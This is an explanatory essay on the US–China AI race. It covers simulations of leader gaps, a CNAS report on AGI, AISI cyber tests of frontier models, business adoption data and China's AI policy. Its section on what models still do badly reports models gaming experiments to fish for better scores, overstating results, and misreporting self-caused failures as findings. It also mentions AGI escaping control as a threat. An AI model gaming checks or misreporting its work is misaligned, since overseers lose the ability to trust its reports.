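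These figures should not be read as odds, because they depend on the settings Sytsma chose. The most important setting is the rate at which a gap in AI quality grows or shrinks by itself, which Sytsma drew evenly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5 a year. At the bottom of the range the gap halves every 2.3 years, and at the top it doubles every 1.4 years. Since five-eighths of the range is above zero, about 62% of the runs assumed self-improving AI from the start.

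The top of the range comes from a short calculation. AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. If AI researchers made progress four times as fast, they would add three times the current rate. Sytsma assumes that half of this progress improves the quality of AI in general, and that rivals fail to copy a quarter of that half:

**1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53**

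The last number is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If rivals copied everything, the result would be zero, and the leader's gap would not compound no matter how fast AI improved. A leader that wants to stay ahead therefore has to keep its discoveries from leaking.

If it can do that, the follower has to act early. In Sytsma's simulations, followers restricted the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure once the leader was five times as rich. A strong version of this policy prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the extreme cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of those with it.

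### What a state could do with AGI

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration national security official, takes up the other half of the problem in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He doesn't predict whether AGI will arrive. He supposes that it exists or is about to, and considers five ways it could change the balance between the United States and China:

- It could speed up economic growth and let a country produce more.
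- It could give a country more influence over the information that people around the world receive.
- It could provide new military capabilities.
- It could escape control or act against its makers' intentions on a large scale.
- It could have political effects, for example if people who lost their jobs turned against their government.

A country that builds AGI could end up weaker than before if it loses control of the system or sets off a political crisis. The benefits are not automatic either, because the country has to find valuable tasks that AGI can do at a lower cost than the alternatives. An AGI that could manage a port slightly better than its current managers, but whose computing cost more than their salaries, would add nothing to national power. Stokes thinks turning AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable.

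The choices also change over time. Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. If nobody can tell when AGI has arrived, a president may not know which phase the country is in.

Most of his nine recommendations are fairly conventional. He says the United States should balance near-term and long-term bets on AI, avoid helping China's AI development, and track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models. It should discuss AGI with allies and with China. It should also counter authoritarian digital infrastructure abroad, offer other countries an alternative that leaves them free to make their own choices, and cushion the social effects at home and abroad.

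The other two caused the argument. Stokes wants the government to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal China's AGI if China gets there first, and to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to prevent that. The options include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and, at the extreme, military strikes on Chinese data centers before AGI is finished. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's observations that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

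William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centers because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness". Stokes acknowledges that strikes could start a general war, but he is asking for a rehearsal. Officials who worked through the targets, the weapons and China's likely response might well conclude that they should never carry out the strikes, and it is better to learn that in an exercise than in a crisis. The danger is that China would hear about the preparations and make its own.

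The proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of his analysis. If AGI does not automatically bring dominance, the United States could probably let China get it first and catch up afterwards. A preventive war with a nuclear power would do terrible harm just to stop China from acquiring something it might not be able to use.

### Hacking, where a few months matter

If a short lead in AI is worth a lot anywhere, it should be in hacking. The work is all software, one good model can do it thousands of times at once, and it doesn't require building a factory first.

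In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

On December 1 the institute published results from a much harder network, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose security design had been reviewed by specialists and which had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded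 in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, already out in July, failed every time.

The test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit their use for hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Even so, a country seven months behind in December would have had models like those of early May, when the best result known was three successes in ten attempts against a much weaker target.

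A lead looks less dramatic on another AISI measure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February estimate that the length of hacking task a frontier model could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a seven-month lead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival can. That may make little difference except against the few targets that are slightly too hard for the rival's model, where it may matter a great deal.

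### If defenders get the same tools

A defender with the same model can use it to find the same holes in her own network and close them first. Software companies already do this. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system widely used on servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Some other suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update. As of early November, British officials expected many more attacks but had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate.

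Many of these fixes protect China as well, because Chinese servers run Linux too. An American agency that finds a serious flaw in shared software must therefore either report it, which protects both countries, or keep it secret for use in an attack, which leaves American hospitals and banks exposed until someone else finds it. The further ahead its model is, the longer the agency can expect to keep the flaw secret.

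Defenders are slower than attackers to put AI to use. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) cites Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who argues that attackers can use AI more freely. A criminal doesn't care if an AI agent crashes the computer it is attacking, but a hospital needs its computers to keep running, so it has to test a fix before installing it and may have to wait until it can safely turn a machine off. If this takes six months, getting the model on the same day as the attacker does little to protect the hospital.

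A lead of several months is probably most useful to a country that uses it to get into a rival's networks and stay there. Some of that access would survive after the rival caught up and fixed the flaws that first let the intruder in, and the rival could never get its stolen secrets back. But to win a war this way, the country would have to use its access to do damage at the right moment, while the rival was trying to stop it.

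### Weapons take longer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American AI designs a much better missile six months before Chinese AI does. Each country then needs three years to build a factory. The American factory makes 50 missiles a month and the Chinese one makes 100. For six months only the United States has the new missile, and it builds 300 of them. After another six months each country has 600, and from then on China has more.

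A larger factory offset a six-month design lead within a year of the first American delivery. The three-year delay is also plausible for advanced manufacturing. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data center. In fields like these, seven months is less than the gap between a project that goes well and one stuck waiting for permits.

### Lindsay's case against easy victory

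Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, doubts that better technology leads to victory even once an army has it. He studied Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), he argues that the attackers needed extensive intelligence, engineering and planning as well as code, and that they delayed Iran's program only modestly.

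In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article for the Texas National Security Review, Lindsay argues that AI has done well in business partly because business is orderly. Companies share standards, courts enforce contracts, and millions of similar transactions produce useful data. War is much less orderly. Each war differs from the last, the enemy hides and lies, and commanders may disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Lindsay therefore expects AI to be more useful for the orderly parts of military life, such as supply and administration, than for fighting.

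In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), he and the economist Avi Goldfarb explain why AI could make people more important in war. As machines make prediction easier, good data and sound judgment become more valuable. A model may estimate that a building is 80% likely to be an enemy headquarters, but someone still has to decide whether that is likely enough to justify bombing it. Because good data matters more, the enemy will try to corrupt it.

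If Lindsay is right, a country with a much better army and slightly worse AI will often beat a country with slightly better AI and a much worse army. But his argument fits systems that make predictions for people better than it fits AI that can plan and act for itself. The models that broke into Zero Energy found routes that nobody had prepared for them, so they evidently needed less order than the older systems did. However, the test didn't include an enemy who fights back, which he thinks is the part of war that matters most.

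AI can be useful on a battlefield without understanding it well, because war confuses both sides and an army may only need to be less confused than its enemy.

### What superintelligence might change

People who expect superintelligence have a better reply, that it would remove the obstacles. An AI far more capable than any general or engineer could gather the data, rewrite the army's procedures and redesign the factories. Situational Awareness predicts that AI will solve robotics and then automate physical labor, which might make the economy grow by tens of percent a year. If that happened, slow missile production would be a temporary problem.

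*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. One of its arguments is that growth after AGI could keep getting faster. If two economies follow the same path a year apart and each doubles every year, the leader is always twice as large. But if an economy on this path doubles in its first year, quadruples in its second and grows eightfold in its third, the leader ends its third year eight times as large as the follower, which is still only a year behind.

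This kind of power would last much longer than the power gained from a stock of software flaws. It would still have limits if nuclear weapons continued to deter, as James Fearon expects in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

The growth would also have to start with robots built in existing factories, using existing mines and power plants, and The Next Web reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. If the United States reached AGI seven months before China and needed two years to build its first wave of automated factories, China would have AGI well before they opened. The United States would keep its advantage only if its AI had improved itself so much in the meantime, and leaked so little, that China's AGI could not match it.

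## How fast AI is improving and how fast it is being used

The case for racing to AGI is based on how quickly models are improving, while the case for putting applications first is based on how slowly organizations adopt them. In 2026 the models improved faster than almost anyone had forecast. Use grew too, but surveys give different figures for how many American businesses use AI at all.

### Capability in 2026

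In September 2026, AI appears to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for a result of this kind was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted such a result, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

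Scores on reasoning tests also rose quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 was scoring 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

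Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, has scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
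| Length of task a model completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

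Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. Forecasts of AI use at work were closer, and the people who expected the wider economy to carry on as normal were right. Company leaders predicted capability well. Todd estimates that most of what they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months.

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Later data raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, not counting any slowdown in compute growth.

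Claims that AI progress had stalled, common after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, were wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by models that reason before they answer. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's complaint that the best models still reasoned shallowly, much as in 2022, is out of date. Sriram Krishnan's view that events had effectively disproved imminent AGI is also out of date, because events have since changed. David Sacks's observation that no company had left the others behind has held up better, since Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, from rival companies, are roughly level on Epoch's index.

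### Falling loss and faster research

A test on which models already score 94% can't show much more improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, warn that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. One alternative to such tests is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, before they teach the model to reason or follow instructions.

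In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

A LessWrong commenter offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, around March 2026. The data fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If the commenter is right, the stall makes the later improvement look steeper, and progress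 may slow again once OpenAI has used up the accumulated research.

Loss misses much of what made GPT-5.2 a far better model than GPT-4. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The sharp break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broader capability indexes. METR's tentative explanation for the gap is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

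METR's investigation of Anthropic bears more directly on recursive self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities had been advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

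Going from a doubling to the tenfold speedup Leopold Aschenbrenner expects would require AI to do nearly all of the research, including the parts it does worst.

### What the best models still do badly

One of those parts is having a new idea and making it work, which Epoch AI tested in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch gave 3,000 hours on AI chips each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training technique. It compared their results with a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes, published too late for either model to have seen it.

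Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but a fair figure is 15% because it slowed training so much. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models couldn't fully match the human method, even though they had probably been trained on the paper describing it.

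This result comes from a single task, and the comparison sets a high bar for AI because the human method was good enough to publish and the human ideas that failed aren't counted. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can do research on its own. METR's and Epoch's findings can both be true if AI speeds up researchers by writing their code and running their experiments while people still supply most of the ideas and check the results.

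Epoch also tested models on its own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of employees. In October the leading models met 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would have sent every task back for revision if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

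*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's benchmark index. An official choosing between them for her agency could learn little from the index.

### How many American businesses use AI

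The Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks on whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied. If the share keeps rising by about eight percentage points a year, half of American businesses will be using AI in late 2029.

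Older figures aren't comparable because the question has changed. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Under that wording, the rate rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then asked about AI used in "any of its business functions", and the rate rose to about 18%. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

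The Census Bureau changed its survey question again on October 19, 2026, because of Trump's order. It now asks whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). A business that uses AI, such as a bakery, may hesitate to say it used "Super Intelligence", so a dip in the next few surveys might not mean that AI use has fallen.

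Other ways of counting give very different answers.

| What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the last two weeks | Sept.–Oct. 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, businesses with 250 or more employees | Average to early Oct. 2026 | 40.7% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | Nov. 2025–Jan. 2026 | 32% |
| Businesses that paid for an AI product | Sept. 2026 | More than half |
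| Firms in four countries whose executives reported AI use | Early 2026 | 69% |

The figure weighted by employment is from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. It means that 32% of workers were employed by a business where somebody used AI, whether or not they used it themselves. Large businesses score higher partly because one user among 300 employees is enough for a yes. The payments figure, in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), comes from Ramp, a company that supplies corporate cards. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample, and a subscription counts even if nobody has opened the software for a month.

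In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that appeared to show large companies cutting back on AI. But AI use at those companies has since risen, from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7%, according to responses to the broader survey question.

### How much they use it, and what they gain

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of businesses that use AI use it in three or fewer functions, most commonly sales. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

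Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. Similarly, in the Census survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and cuts. Both surveys predate the models that did so well later in 2026.

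The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is a little under half a percentage point a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is much lower, at no more than 0.66% over ten years. (He measures output for a given amount of both labor and capital, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.) His calculation has three parts. AI could help with about 20% of work, doing so would be profitable in about 23% of those cases, and costs would fall by about 14% where it happened:

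**0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%**

The first two numbers date from when models were much weaker. If AI could now help with 40% of work, and using it were profitable in 60% of those cases (both figures are invented), the gain would be about 3.5%, even if the saving per task stayed the same. Better models can therefore raise the estimate a lot, but only if businesses use them.

Revenue is the best sign that customers find AI worth paying for. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in $100 billion a year, more than superforecasters had expected for December. *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario, put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. But $100 billion is about a third of one percent of American GDP, and much of it came from abroad or from consumers. Growth has also been uneven. Fortune reported in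 December that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months.

### Federal agencies and the Pentagon

Figures for the federal government are older and cruder. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in July 2025 that 11 agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Uses of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, rose from 32 to 282. These counts ignore how many people use each system, so a chatbot for 50,000 employees counts the same as a trial with five testers.

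The Pentagon moved faster, opening a platform called GenAI.mil to about 3 million people in December 2025. Two months later it said that more than a million had used it, which is a wider reach than most companies have managed. But that number includes anyone who logged in once, and it doesn't show whether, for example, a supply office now orders parts any sooner.

Agencies face obstacles other than price. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the government their tools for $1. But a cloud service still needs a federal security authorization, and an agency then has to approve its own use of the service. Classified networks require separate approval. Agencies told the Government Accountability Office that they struggled to comply with existing federal policies, find enough technical resources and money, and keep their own AI rules up to date. Many also keep their records in old systems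 that don't work together, and their employees need training.

Hegseth's goal of delivering new models within 30 days and Trump's order to revise buying procedures deal with purchasing and approval. A department could meet both deadlines and still have a very good model that can't read the department's maintenance records.

### The "drop-in worker"

People who expect AGI soon respond to these adoption figures by arguing that better AI will remove the obstacles. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts AI that works as a "drop-in remote worker". Companies need much more preparation to benefit from today's tools than from a new employee, who gets an account, reads the files, asks colleagues what the files leave out, and is useful within weeks. American employers hire about five million people a month without reorganizing each time. If AI could join a company in the same way,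 adopting it would be more like hiring than like installing electricity.

Aschenbrenner also expects the change to be sudden. He argues that fitting today's models into a business takes so much work that many companies won't finish before a model arrives that can do the fitting itself. If he is right, low adoption in 2026 is weak evidence about adoption in 2028.

Some evidence supports him. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from its October study because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step, though it had got little out of a model that was nearly good enough.

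In METR's trial of early-2025 models, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says newer models do speed developers up, although it also raises doubts about continuing to measure this with randomized trials. This speedup did not require software companies to reorganize. But programming is unusually easy to hand over to AI because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, whereas a lawyer can't test a contract that way.

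The need to check AI's work is a large part of the counterargument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task takes an employee five hours and checking an AI's version takes one. If the AI's version is usable half the time and she has to start again otherwise, she spends 3.5 hours on average. At 90% she spends 1.5 hours. Even at 100% she spends an hour, because she doesn't know in advance that the work is good. Dropping the check at that point would save her employer the full hour, while going from 90% to 100% saved only half an hour.

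Whether a hospital can stop checking an AI's work depends on who is liable for mistakes. A hospital can fire a careless clerk, and a regulator can revoke a doctor's license, but neither threat works on software, so someone at the hospital has to answer for what the AI does. Greater accuracy makes that responsibility easier to accept, but it doesn't settle who is liable, and the hospital's insurer may want years of records before the checking stops. Models that exaggerate their results, as both did in Epoch's research test, also need more checking than their accuracy alone would suggest.

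The other objection is that a drop-in AI worker speeds up only the task it takes over. If an AI processes a benefit claim in a minute but the file then waits three weeks for a supervisor's signature, the applicant gets her money hardly any sooner. The factory owners Jeffrey Ding describes had the same problem when they replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. An AI could recommend dropping the signature requirement, but managers would have to agree, and in a government office Congress might have to change the law.

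In the large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers expected decades to pass between human-level AI and the full automation of labor. But their median date for full automation had moved from 2164 to 2116 between one round of the survey and the next. Their prediction that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 is another reason not to give their timelines much weight.

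If better models remove the obstacles, adoption should have sped up in 2026, and the Census figures suggest it did. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at 17% to 20% from December to early May, so the rate had risen less than three percentage points since November. It then rose more than 4.5 points in the next five months. Some businesses may just have been catching up with their plans, since the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that more than 20% had expected to be using AI in the first half of the year.

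Adoption has sped up, but only modestly compared with the change in the models, and better models may matter less for ordinary work than for mathematics. Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for the hardest tasks, but for most purposes he finds it not much better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A baker who uses AI to write advertisements has little reason to do anything differently. An AI that could serve as a drop-in worker would change how businesses use AI more visibly than how many use it. For example, companies that now use it in three functions would begin to use it in ten.

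## Whether China is racing to AGI or spreading applications

People who want the United States to reach AGI first point to Chinese laboratories that are openly trying to build it, while people who put applications first point to a Chinese government that wants AI in every factory and clinic. In 2025 Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project made the first argument, and Schmidt himself later made the second.

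### What "AI Plus" counts

The main evidence that China is focusing on applications is the "AI Plus" initiative, which its cabinet, the State Council (2025), set out in August 2025. It aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its best-known targets are a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

These targets apply to "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents", so meeting them wouldn't mean that 70% of the economy was using AI. The devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. A family with a new phone might count, even if nobody in it used the AI features.

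The State Council also didn't specify whether the 70% is a share of people, households, companies or devices sold. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* found no guidance on how officials will measure it. According to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the government's 2026 subsidies for consumer goods cover AI-powered devices. Those subsidies could bring the target closer without changing how any business works. So the 70% can't be compared with the US Census Bureau's finding that about a quarter of American businesses use AI.

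Much of the rest of AI Plus resembles the program Jeffrey Ding recommends for the United States. It calls for sites where companies can test AI applications, more training in AI skills, and rules that tolerate failed trials. Universities would give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. The document also calls for progress on very large computing clusters and new model designs, both of which would help with AGI. But as Transformer points out, it never mentions AGI.

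### The line in the five-year plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, lists several areas of research, including agents and robotics, and then calls for China to explore paths toward *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which means AGI or something like it. Trivium China describes this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document.

*Tongyong* means general or general-purpose, and *rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence. Together they form the usual Chinese term for AGI, but the phrase can also mean AI with many uses, such as a chatbot, as opposed to a program that only reads X-rays. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, the writer Johanna Costigan translates it as "general-purpose AI". She says the term describes how widely a tool can be used, while American definitions of AGI usually compare a system with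 the human mind.

A LessWrong discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, points out that the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Trivium's claim of a first is therefore right only if the earlier plan used the phrase to mean general-purpose AI rather than AGI.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks that was a safe reading in 2017 but no longer is. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian notes that the 2026 plan goes on to discuss "general-purpose large models" separately, which suggests that the earlier phrase means something more. The plan's list of brain research projects also includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", which seems to mean something other than a chatbot.

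Local governments have used the term more loosely. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* cites two competitions in December 2023 for applications of *tongyong* AI, one in Inner Mongolia with more than 120 companies and one in Anhui province with more than 300 teams. No AGI existed in 2023, so the organizers presumably meant the large models of the time.

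Even if the five-year plan means AGI, it commits the government to very little. The economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, but Costigan finds only this one modest reference to AGI. The government's 2026 work report, which covers the year's priorities, doesn't mention AGI. The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China self-reliant in chips and other key technologies, but only for exploration of AGI.

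The wording of national plans is weak evidence of whether a country is pursuing AGI. America's AI Action Plan doesn't mention AGI either, yet OpenAI is still trying to build it. What companies are building and what the government pays for are better evidence.

### The case that China is not racing

Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He said they want AI to improve many industries and services, and that Chinese companies are competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and robotics.

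Chan gives examples of how Chinese developers pursue efficiency. They rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the model for each piece of text and so need less computing per answer. Alibaba and the start-up Moonshot AI also store the numbers in some of their models with four bits each. Models commonly use sixteen, so this cuts the memory needed to about a quarter, but it can reduce accuracy. American companies also use both techniques, but Chan says efficiency is much more central to Chinese research.

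Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now". He sees AI Plus as continuing the party's thinking about AI from six years earlier. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, as the application-focused camp in Washington does.

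The spending figures support this view. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Zhipu, a leading Chinese start-up, had raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, compared with the $13 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI.

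The Chinese government has not made up the difference. An essay in The Wire China found no sign of major investment in a Manhattan Project-style effort to build AGI. Transformer reported that the government had made no concerted move to centralize compute, a step the publication considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt to build AGI by scaling up models.

That point needs updating, because China announced a lot of new computing capacity in the summer of 2026:

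- In June, Udinmwen (2026), in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*, reported a $295 billion plan for a national grid of data centers, running mostly on Chinese chips.
- In July, officials and engineers described a national grid that would make computing as easy to use as a light switch, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), an article in a state newspaper.
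- The same month, the city of Beijing was aiming to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing by the end of the year, as Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world’s factory*, reported. That is very roughly what 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips supply.
- In September, China Money Network's *China’s Ambitious Plan to Quadruple AI Computing Capacity by 2030* (2026) reported a national target. If the starting point is 2026, it requires growth of about 41% a year.

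This is a large investment, but most of it looks better suited to using AI than to a race for AGI. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains in the DigiChina forum that the national network is meant to pool computing power and send work to data centers with spare capacity. This arrangement suits a machine shop that needs an hour of computing. It is less suited to training a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips or more. Those chips exchange results constantly, so they usually sit close together.

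The $295 billion is also modest by American standards. It is less than half of what the four American companies planned to spend in a single year, and Chan says American data centers are already deploying hundreds of thousands of AI chips. It would be a much clearer sign of a race if the government built one of the "ultra-large" clusters that the five-year plan proposes exploring and gave it to a single laboratory.

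### The case that it is

Several Chinese companies say publicly that they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said so, and Qian reports that DeepSeek is betting on three routes: mathematics and code, language, and models that also handle images and other kinds of input. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was "a certainty" and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence.

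Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, has the same ambition. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes an AI that acts in the physical world, observes the result and modifies itself. He said this shortly before the company listed its shares, when a grand goal helps attract investors. American executives have similar reasons to talk about AGI, but their companies have much more money to spend on developing it.

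The government supports some of this work. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, one of the two institutes named in the Special Competitive Studies Project's memo, was founded in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. It aims to build agents with the core mental abilities of a person. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a center for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who believes AGI must be able to act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping.

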